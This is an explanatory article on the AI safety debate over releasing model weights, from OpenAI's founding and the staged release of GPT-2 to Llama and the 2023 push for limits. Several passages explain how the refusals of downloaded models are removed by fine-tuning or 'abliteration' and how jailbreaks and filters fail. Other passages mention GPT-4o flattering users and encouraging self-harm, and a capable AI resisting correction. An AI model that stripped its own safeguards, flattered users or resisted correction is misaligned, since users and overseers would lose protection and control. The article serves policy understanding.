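# Publishing or withholding AI model weights: the debate in AI safety and how positions changed

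## What publishing a model's weights means

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters, called weights, that anyone may download, run and alter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and many other developers have published such models. The most capable systems of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are closed, which means the weights stay private and users send requests to a company's computers and receive answers. People who worry about catastrophic risk from AI have disagreed for years about whether developers should keep publishing weights as models grow more capable. Much of that disagreement rests on what a downloader receives and what the developer gives up.

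### Weights, files and hardware

A language model is a very long calculation that turns text into numbers, combines them with a fixed set of other numbers called weights, and produces a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the predictions. The plan of the calculation, called the architecture, is short by comparison and often public. Nearly everything the model has learned is in the weights. Nobody can read a fact or a refusal from a single weight, but anyone who has all the weights and the code to run them has a working copy of the model.

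The Beijing company Moonshot AI published its model Kimi K3 for download in July 2026. One user's copy of *Kimi K3* on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, has a page of documentation and 96 weight files of about 17 gigabytes each, or some 1.6 terabytes in all. Moonshot's own repository also contains configuration files, deployment instructions and a licence, according to LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out*.

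The memory a model needs is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the size of each. Moonshot AI says Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored in four bits (half a byte), so they take up at least about 1.4 terabytes. The model uses only 104 billion weights for any one piece of text, because it runs each piece through only 16 of its 896 "experts" (blocks of weights). This saves computing time but very little memory, since the next piece of text may need different experts. Dell lists only one compatible machine, a server built on NVIDIA's B300 data-centre chips. Eight of those chips have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough for the weights and some working space. Operators can also split the model across several machines on a fast network. The *Kimi K3* recipe for vLLM, a program for serving models, gives the settings for this.

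Small models need much less hardware. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* page reports that IBM has published a 500-million-parameter model for converting documents that runs on one graphics processor. At two bytes per weight, it would take up about a gigabyte. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a much more general model, would need some 14 gigabytes at four bits per weight, which a good home computer can hold. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that fits on a phone and needs no signal. So "open-weight" covers systems that differ several thousandfold in size, and an argument about the largest may not apply to the smallest.

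### Four kinds of access

Open weights, in the plain sense, are weights that the developer publishes on terms that let people do more or less what they like with them. A current example is GLM-5.3-Flash, a model of 321 billion parameters from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Its MIT licence, a short standard text, lets anyone use, change, share and sell the software. The larger GLM-5.3 has its own licence, with one added condition for firms that sell access to it. In early September 2026, noze's *GLM-5.3* counted almost five times as many downloads for the Flash version as for the larger model.

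Open-source AI requires more than published weights. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has published a definition for AI. It also requires the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If a developer cannot lawfully share some of the data, a full description is enough. A Swiss public consortium has been as open as any developer. It trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. Such releases are rare, and none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined in August 2026 included the information about training data that OSI requires.

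Journalists and developers often use "open-weight" and "open source" interchangeably. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Kimi as both, but NVIDIA lists the size, collection and labelling of Kimi K3's training data as undisclosed, so the model does not meet OSI's definition of open source. Someone who wants to misuse the model needs its weights but not its training data, so the missing data mainly affects scientists trying to find out why the model behaves as it does, for whom it is a serious loss.

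A restricted licence sits between open weights and ordinary commercial terms. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on 4 November 2026. Its licence lets people use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model under two conditions, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. The French company Mistral also attached a revenue condition to its Medium 3.5 model, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Terms like these protect the developer's income and bind firms that have something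 to lose by breaking them, but they do very little to stop a person who already intends to commit a crime.

Anthropic's Claude models are available only through a service. Customers use them through an app or an interface for programmers (an API) and never hold the weights. Many people also use open-weight models through a service, because they may download 1.6 terabytes of weights but can't run a model that large. Moonshot itself sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro. These models are still open-weight because anyone is allowed to download a copy, even if few people do.

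### What changes at release

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats a list of five properties of open weights that Kapoor and colleagues drew up in 2024. Open weights broaden access, allow more customisation, and let users adapt and run the model locally. The developer cannot withdraw access, or monitor and moderate use. All five properties arise because the copy is on somebody else's machine, which is why it has been so hard to keep the benefits without the risks.

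According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a company that hosts its model can monitor use, limit requests, spot odd patterns, close accounts, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down, but it loses all of these powers over any copy that someone downloads. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. If evaluators had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that OpenAI released that August, the company could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but the old copies would have kept working.

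Publishing weights is largely irreversible, but Hugging Face and similar sites can delist a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Delisting does not remove copies already on private disks, and anyone who has one can upload it elsewhere. Developers also keep some ability to monitor a model after release. They can study modified versions that people post publicly, look for the kinds of abuse that appear on comparable closed services, or build identifying marks into the model or its output. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes these methods and acknowledges that they do not close the gap in visibility.

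Publishing a model's weights gives users control that the developer gives up. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings and repeat each other's experiments on a version that will not change. Companies and hospitals can use the model while keeping confidential records on their own machines. Others can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than the original training. Tech.eu reports, for example, that researchers in Lausanne worked with the Red Cross on an open medical model tuned to the organisation's humanitarian guidelines.

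Users can also keep a model once they have downloaded its weights. On 12 June 2026 a US export order required Anthropic to stop serving Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. The company could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). Businesses that had built on the model lost it without notice. Such an order could not have cut off a copy running on a customer's own server. For a business in that position, this permanence is the main reason to choose open weights, though it also alarms people who fear misuse.

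### One request, two models

Suppose someone uses the same words to ask a closed service and a downloaded copy of an equally capable model for step-by-step help in making a nerve agent. This scenario is plausible, since Mozilla estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones.

A user of a closed service needs an account, so the company may know their name, payment card or employer, and it may reserve sensitive functions for customers it has vetted. Anyone with a downloaded copy can run it without an account. The Licence may forbid criminal use, but nobody is in a position to notice a breach.

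The company typically passes the request through an input filter, a separate and usually smaller program that checks for dangerous subjects before the main model receives the text. An output filter does the same for the answer. Developers can publish filters alongside open weights, and an honest business building a product on the model may want them, but anyone else can leave them out. Casper and colleagues call such external tools trivial to disable, because the person running the model also decides what runs alongside it.

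If a request gets past the input filter, the model itself may still refuse it. Developers train models on examples of declining dangerous requests, and because this training changes the weights, an unaltered download will probably refuse the request just as the closed model does. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that with open weights the safeguards "are gone", which is a little too strong for an unaltered copy. But anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning or by "abliteration", a procedure that edits the weights so that the model stops refusing. They may not have to do this themselves, since Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated". *Beyond the binary*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), notes that users sometimes weaken refusals by accident while fine-tuning for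 harmless purposes.

A model that refuses a request may still have the knowledge to answer it. A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of both the hosted and downloadable versions by leaving the material out of the training data. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Metro Libre reports that, by the company's own figures, the released model solves 81 per cent of a set of hard security problems, compared with 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version. The reduction is modest, and a determined user can try to train the missing material back in, though researchers are working on ways to make that harder.

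The closed service keeps records, so the company may notice if the person rewords the request twenty times to find a phrasing that gets through (a "jailbreak"). It can then close the account, tell the authorities and fix the weakness for every user at once. Anthropic banned and reported accounts after it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. With the downloaded copy, the person can make any number of attempts offline without anyone else knowing.

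Two of these safeguards remain after the weights are downloaded, the trained refusals and the gaps in the model's knowledge, and whoever holds the weights can take as long as they like to remove the refusals and fill the gaps. Closed services are also vulnerable, since jailbreaks succeed against them too and some let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can allow the same tampering. But an attacker on a closed service has to get through several imperfect barriers while somebody may be watching. People who cannot afford the hardware to run Kimi K3 are an intermediate case, because they have to rent hardware or use a host, which may run its own filters and keep its own records.

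### The AI safety community

"The AI safety community" is a loose name for people who work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. It includes academic researchers, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profit institutes, funders such as Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), campaign groups such as PauseAI, and some staff at the companies that build the models. For example, the paper by Casper and colleagues has 22 authors, including academics at MIT and Stanford, staff of the UK institute, the director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and a researcher at Hugging Face, a company whose business is sharing models. They agreed on a list of unsolved technical problems, but they may not agree on which models a developer should publish.

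The community has no formal membership or spokesperson, and views differ both between and within its organisations. Many positions are also conditional. CFG rejects a simple choice between open and closed and wants release to depend on demonstrated safety, while *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the later version of its report, concludes that developers must not release a model at all if they cannot do so safely. Quoting only one of these points could give a misleading impression of CFG's position. Silence is even harder to interpret, because someone who stops arguing for a policy may have changed their mind or may only have decided that the policy cannot win. Any claim that the community's position changed therefore has to rest on what particular people and organisations said, when they said it, and which models they were discussing.

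By 2023, many people in AI safety were arguing for limits on publishing the weights of the most capable models, though others had opposed limits all along. Many of those supporters said little about the subject during 2024 and 2025, while some kept arguing for limits. In 2026, some are arguing for limits again.

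## OpenAI's founding promise and the staged release of GPT-2

The founding of OpenAI in December 2015 prompted people worried about AI risk to argue about openness, several years before anyone had a language model worth withholding. OpenAI began as a non-profit research group with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. It announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. According to Fortune (2015), the founders seemed uneasy that commercial interests guided the research that large companies published.

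Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, saying that he expected the group's work to surpass human intelligence one day and that anything it developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good, so if many people had AIs, they would contain the few bad actors, whereas nothing could oppose a single all-powerful AI that went wrong. The founders' case for openness was therefore a safety argument about the danger of concentrated power.

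### Why openness might help the careless

Six days after the announcement, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published a long objection, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought the founders were worried about the wrong danger. They assumed that somebody would be able to use a superhuman AI, for good or ill. Alexander doubted this because of the control problem: computers do what people tell them to do, which is often different from what people meant, and a capable enough system might resist correction.

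He replaced Dr. Evil with a race between a careful developer, Dr. Good, and a careless one, Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good would spend years testing a system, so Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests, wins if they start even. Dr. Good can win only with a head start, which might happen if the best researchers all joined the careful side. But if Dr. Good publishes each discovery, Dr. Amoral can download the work and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the least careful person in the world decides how soon the system is used.

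Alexander's remaining premise was that there might be a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human ability in about a month. There would then be no period in which many people held comparable AIs that kept one another in check. He granted that OpenAI's approach made sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. But he thought monopoly was a tolerable danger in that case, since governments break up companies that grow too strong and competitors undercut them. In a hard takeoff the danger was extinction, which he was unwilling to risk in order to avoid a monopoly.

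The argument for protecting a head start depends on the condition that the people who hold it are careful, and Alexander himself feared the leading teams were already rushing. Bill Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, challenged the other condition. He believed the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources, and he wanted public opinion to turn against secret projects of that size.

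*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016), examined the question more systematically. The journal *Global Policy* published it in 2017. Bostrom used "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. He did not focus on trained weights.

Bostrom thought openness was fairly easy to justify in the short run. Any number of people can use the same code at almost no extra cost, so sharing spreads existing techniques. The effect on progress is less certain over a somewhat longer period. A rule that forced every company to share might reduce the profits that fund research, while a single laboratory that chose to share would probably speed up the field. He expected faster progress over these periods to do more good than harm.

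The long run is different because openness makes the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. Bostrom supposed that a safety mechanism might take six months to build and test after the rest of the system worked. A developer with a lead of two years, say, could take those six months and stay ahead, but a developer one month ahead would lose its lead. If there are enough close rivals, at least one will probably go ahead without the safeguard. The same is true if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, since only a developer with a large lead can accept the slower speed.

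Bostrom also saw long-run benefits in openness, which makes it less likely that a small group keeps the gains of advanced AI for itself. Outsiders may also judge a system's safety better than its builders, who can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance. But he did not share Altman's hope that many AIs would reliably restrain one another, because developers who start from the same published code may all reproduce the same flaw. He tentatively concluded that a tighter race would increase existential risk. He recommended openness about safety techniques and goals, but was much warier of openness about science and code.

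Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that people disagreed about openness both inside and outside the AI safety community.

### Sharing less over time

One possible compromise was to share early and stop later. Bostrom reasoned that if dangerous AI was still far off, current discoveries would have spread anyway by the time they mattered, so sharing them early would do little harm. But people who fear a monopoly want a binding promise to share, and a project that keeps the option of closing cannot credibly make one.

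OpenAI's founders had kept that option from the start. In an email of November 2015, three weeks before the public announcement, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The email is reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On 2 January 2016 an unnamed correspondent sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments, and Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the hard-takeoff argument and did not dispute it. As they got closer to building AI, he replied, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, not that OpenAI had to share the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right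 strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) published the exchange eight years later, in response to a lawsuit by Musk, to show that he had never understood the mission to require open-sourcing advanced AI. The emails support that account of what the founders agreed among themselves, but they are much harder to reconcile with Altman's statement to Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. The public position softened fairly soon. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired* saying that OpenAI might not immediately share a potentially dangerous technology. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

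### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI linked that prediction to a release decision on 14 February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, nearly two thousand times fewer than Kimi K3, and OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages. It could continue a given opening for a page or more in fairly coherent prose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish a much smaller version, a technical paper and some code for generating text. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data.

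OpenAI's stated concern was ordinary misuse. People might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. The announcement did not mention a hard takeoff or the race to superintelligence, although its authors included Sutskever, as well as Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They called the decision an experiment and said they were not sure it was right. They knew other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to limit how many would do so at first, to give the field time to discuss what it should publish.

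At that point OpenAI had promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI switched in May to "staged release", the gradual publication of larger and larger versions.

| 2019 | Parameters released | Share of full model | What OpenAI gave as grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Fear of deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale from the full model |
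| May | 355 million | 23% | Lower risk than the full model; many others could already train one like it |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Research with partners on misuse and benefits |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Little gain in credibility over the last size; no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later restated them.)

Between stages, OpenAI watched for signs of misuse, demand from people with good uses for the model, and evidence that others were about to publish something similar. It also gave the unreleased versions to outside researchers under a legal agreement, and by August it had four partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model, and the University of Oregon studied bias. The University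 of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the model's text after someone had fine-tuned the model.

Their results were mostly not reassuring. In one Cornell group of readers, 72 per cent judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the machine-written samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects a human and a model working together. Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and got synthetic propaganda for each. OpenAI thought a useful detector would need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time. One that misjudged five per cent of genuine posts would wrongly flag 50,000 in every million. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output.

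OpenAI nevertheless published the full model in November. The Cornell team had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model on a ten-point scale, and the averages, from smallest to largest, were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. Readers found the largest model barely more convincing than the one already public, so OpenAI concluded that releasing it would add little risk. This is an early case of reasoning about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a credibility score does not measure how cheaply somebody can produce propaganda or whether the propaganda changes anyone's mind.

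OpenAI also had less reason to withhold the model as other groups built their own. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Several of these developers also withheld their larger models. Hugging Face did not release a large version of its conversational model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of Grover, a system that writes news articles, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. In August nobody had yet published a model as large as the full GPT-2. By November others had released larger ones, and OpenAI said it was finishing its staged release to give the field a complete test case. The delay was therefore effective for at least six months, partly because competitors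 cooperated, but it could not have remained so for much longer.

### The charge of false alarm

Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. They said that calling a text generator too dangerous to publish was good advertising and kept other scientists from checking the claim. They had some grounds for this. In a footnote to the February announcement, OpenAI admitted that it had chosen the sample texts by hand. Even on familiar subjects, the model produced reasonable text only about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. But OpenAI volunteered all of this, along with its doubts about the decision. It is hard to establish OpenAI's motives from outside, but easier to judge whether it exaggerated the danger.

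In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. OpenAI acknowledged that its search had limits, since a developer can't see what people do with a downloaded copy. Still, the delay probably prevented little harm, because machine-written propaganda on the scale feared in February would probably have left traces, and the feared harms did not visibly follow the full release.

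OpenAI hedged its February announcement heavily, so it would be unfair to treat it as a confident prediction that failed.

The people who knew GPT-2 best overestimated how soon others would abuse it, which is a reason to discount similar forecasts somewhat. But GPT-2 lost its thread within a page or two, so its harmlessness is weak evidence about models that can do far more. Opponents of limits on release can still draw the broader lesson that warnings about later models deserve no more belief than this one did. That lesson is mistaken but easy to remember, and people who ask for caution still face the charge of false alarm.

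Staged release also remained in use after GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended outside audits during a staged release and proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists staged release among the standard methods and gives an example of how it can fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and somebody leaked the weights after 12 days. Developers can't take back published weights, so staging also relies on the smaller model giving some warning of what the larger one will do while the larger release can still be canceled. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until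 2025.

### Copying an algorithm and copying a model

In a footnote to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which he published in August 2026 on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains why his original objection no longer fits. He writes that he and other early critics did not yet know about computing power, training and scaling. They assumed that AI would take the form of algorithms that could simply leak, so anyone, including Dr. Amoral, could have become a frontier laboratory by downloading one. Progress instead depends on enormous training runs. Alexander says that someone who downloads a model today can use it but can't improve upon it. He now describes himself as neutral on open weights.

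People often improve downloaded models by fine-tuning them, but a careless developer would still need much more computing power to train a successor. Hibbard had pointed to this need in 2016, and Bostrom had named computing power and data as the things that would still separate developers who shared everything else. The race argument therefore still has some force for rivals who have large computing resources and could learn from what a leader publishes, but it has lost most of its force for everyone else. The need for computing power to train a successor doesn't affect the worry OpenAI raised about GPT-2, because someone who wants to write propaganda or break into a computer only needs to run the model.

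## Meta's Llama models and the 2023 campaign against release

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA (later spelled Llama) only to researchers whose applications it approved. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, more than forty times as many as GPT-2. According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), people had posted the weights on several websites within a week, in breach of Meta's terms. The weights also spread through BitTorrent, which lets users copy files directly from one another's computers, so closing a single site could not stop the copying.

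In March, Stanford researchers built Alpaca, a chatbot that imitated ChatGPT, for less than 600 dollars by fine-tuning LLaMA on sample answers from one of OpenAI's closed models. They took it offline over cost and safety concerns but left the code and instructions public. Anderljung and colleagues cite Alpaca as an example of how fast capabilities spread, though they note later evidence that models trained this way do not match the ones they imitate. Alpaca is better evidence that someone can change how a downloaded model behaves for a few hundred dollars.

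### The senators, Llama 2 and the protest

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. On 6 June 2023 they wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the leak, asking nine questions and giving him nine days to answer.

The senators acknowledged that open models let outsiders find flaws and propose fixes, and that closed development might entrench the largest companies. But they thought hosted models were easier to update and control, at least for now. They accused Meta of failing to make any meaningful risk assessment, although it should have known that the model would spread. As an example of the missing protections, they cited a request for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money. ChatGPT refused, but LLaMA wrote the note.

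The comparison was a little unfair, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, while LLaMA was a raw text predictor meant for researchers. The senators had also found only fairly mild uses of the leaked model, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. They were worried about spam, fraud, malware and harassment, much as OpenAI had been about GPT-2. They went further in their sixth question, asking whether Meta had any guidelines for deciding that a model was too capable to publish.

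Supporters of open-source AI saw the letter as a threat, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Zuckerberg declined to comment on it, but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone who accepted its licence. Commercial use was free except for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which needed Meta's permission.

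Meta took more care with Llama 2 than with the first Llama model. It published a chat version trained to refuse dangerous requests, along with a long account of its testing. But it also published the base model, which lacked that training, so anyone who wanted a model without refusals could start there. The chat version's refusals were also easy to remove. In October, Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they had fine-tuned the refusals out of a 13-billion-parameter version for less than 200 dollars while preserving its general abilities.

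On 29 September 2023 protesters gathered outside Meta's office in San Francisco to object to what they called the "irreversible proliferation" of its models. Their organiser, Holly Elmore, told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that anyone can modify a published model and nobody can recall it. In 2019, by contrast, critics had attacked OpenAI for holding a model back. Much of the dispute that followed the protest was about whether "proliferation", a term from arms control, suited a language model.

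### What safety researchers asked for

Anderljung and colleagues had used the same term in July, the month Meta released Llama 2. Their group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and people from universities and policy institutes. They wrote about "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models capable enough that they might seriously endanger public safety. Training such a model cost tens of millions of dollars, but using it cost far less, so many more people could afford to misuse a dangerous model than to build one. Publishing the weights would give all those people access.

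They called open-sourcing "an important public good" and did not want to end it. They compared their proposal to the practice of security researchers who find a hole in a program and keep quiet until the maker has fixed it. Developers would hold back the most capable models until they could show how to deploy them safely. How freely they could release a model would depend on what they and outside experts found when they tested it:

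| Finding | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | No extra limits | A chatbot that answers primary-school biology questions |
| None found, but much uncertainty | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch for a period, perhaps 12 months | An assistant that can digest the scientific literature but has no new ideas |
| Some severe risks, some safe uses | Check customers, restrict fine-tuning and monitor use | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also help someone evade them |
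| Severe risks that nobody can reliably reduce | Do not deploy, and consider deleting the model | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture |

The third rule would in practice forbid publishing the weights, because its checks work only on a hosted model. The second resembles the staged release of GPT-2, except that a government could enforce it. Anderljung and colleagues thought voluntary rules would probably not be enough. They suggested letting a regulator punish developers who broke safety standards, or requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. They also warned that licensing the AI systems of 2023 might be too burdensome for the risks they posed.

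A regulator would need a way to tell which models to examine before anyone had trained them. One option was to examine models whose training would use at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, known as FLOP. The group noted that a developer could publish a model just under this threshold and someone else could then train it past the threshold. They suggested some minimal requirements for publishing models that had used a tenth or a hundredth as much computing power.

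Llama 2 would have fallen below even the lowest of these thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Meta trained the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on two trillion tokens, or about 8 × 10²³ operations. So the protesters and the policy researchers wanted different things, at least in the short run. The protesters objected to what Meta was already doing, while the researchers wanted rules in place before anyone released the weights of a far stronger model.

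Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made the fullest case for limits that autumn in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). Several of them had also worked on the July paper. They accepted that openness had done much more good than harm in ordinary software and in most AI up to then, and that existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers. They expected this to change soon for some models, mainly because they thought the comparison with software would no longer hold.

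When a programmer finds a hole in open-source software, she can often write a fix that everyone installs. Flaws in a large model take more time and money to study. The fixes are seldom straightforward, and many downloaded copies would never receive them. Attackers can also study the weights for weaknesses and fine-tune the model to be better at something harmful. Opponents of release thought openness would still help defenders, but would help attackers more as models improved.

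Seger and colleagues also asked whether there were safer ways to get the benefits people want from open models. A developer could allow outside scrutiny by giving researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers get, without handing over the weights. It could speed up progress through secure collaborations and staged releases, and spread control over AI by letting the public take part in decisions about how to develop and govern it. The last substitute is the weakest, because someone with a vote on a company's policy still has no model if the company ignores the vote or goes bankrupt, whereas a researcher with special access can test a model nearly as well as one who has downloaded it. Seger and colleagues admitted that all the alternatives had shortcomings.

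They recommended that developers assess how others might modify a model before deciding whether to publish it, and that standards bodies work out which combinations of components are safe to release. They also recommended that governments enforce safety measures through liability, fines or licences where the stakes are high enough. They added that some models would be too risky to publish "at least initially", but might become safe once society had better defences.

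*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a survey, gives some idea of how widely specialists shared this view. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The questions covered 50 practices for laboratories trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. One was that these laboratories should keep the weights of powerful models private "unless they can demonstrate that it is sufficiently safe" to publish them.

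Forty-three of the 51 respondents agreed with this (84.3 per cent), 29 of them strongly. Seven disagreed (13.7 per cent) and one was neutral. The experts agreed with nearly everything on the list, and average support for a practice was 85.2 per cent. This item was among the more contested, since on average only 4.6 per cent of respondents disagreed with a practice. Laboratory staff, including those at some laboratories that would benefit if rivals could not publish, supported it no more strongly than academics did.

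Schuett and colleagues had sought out people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew. The result therefore describes opinion among a few dozen specialists in that field, and is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. The survey item also left "powerful" and "sufficiently safe" undefined, so someone who had no objection to the release of Llama 2 could consistently have agreed with it. Schuett and colleagues first labelled the item "No open-sourcing" and later changed this to "no unsafe open-sourcing" to prevent misunderstanding.

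### Why opinion hardened

The survey cannot show a change because nobody had asked the same people the same question earlier. Clearer evidence of a change is that OpenAI had presented the GPT-2 delay as a voluntary experiment, while in 2023 researchers were asking governments to enforce limits. Several developments contributed to this shift at once, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

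GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was far more capable than GPT-2, and early studies of whether chatbots might help someone make a biological weapon added to the alarm. The leading papers predicted that abilities would appear without much warning, and a developer who discovers a dangerous ability after publishing the weights cannot undo the release. The papers still did not claim that existing models were dangerous enough to justify a ban.

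The leak showed that a company can't send weights to a large number of approved researchers and expect them to stay private. This is an argument against partial release, but it supports limits on publishing less than it may appear to, because people drew opposite lessons from it. Those who favour limits may conclude that weights need much tighter security, while opponents may conclude that weights will get out anyway, so the public might as well have them.

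The ease of removing safeguards bears more directly on the decision to publish. If users couldn't remove refusals after downloading a model, Meta could have released a capable one that still refused the worst requests, and much of the disagreement would have been unnecessary. Meta made a serious attempt at this with Llama 2, but its safeguards could be removed for little money. This reason for caution has the best evidence of any given in 2023. The evidence shows that a publisher can't rely on refusals, though it doesn't show that the model contains dangerous knowledge.

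Finally, people who wanted limits had reason to think they might get them. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee in May that he agreed with calls for a new agency to regulate AI. The day after the letter to Zuckerberg, Hawley's office published *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*, which proposed a licence for those working on generative models. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, wanted government to stop companies from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. The real prospect of licensing gave safety researchers reason to write detailed proposals and open-source developers reason to fight them.

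The experts answered the survey after GPT-4 and the leak, but before the senators' letter, Llama 2, the protest and *BadLlama*, so the later campaign against Meta was not the reason most of them favoured limits on powerful models.

### The concentration-of-power argument

The opposition had also formed before Llama 2. On 30 May 2023, as leading AI developers and scientists were warning about extinction from AI, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, Arvind Narayanan studies the effects of AI on society, and Jeremy Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches machine learning for free.

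In July Howard (2023) developed the point in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which began as a critical review of the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that AI might become as powerful as they feared. His argument then runs as follows:

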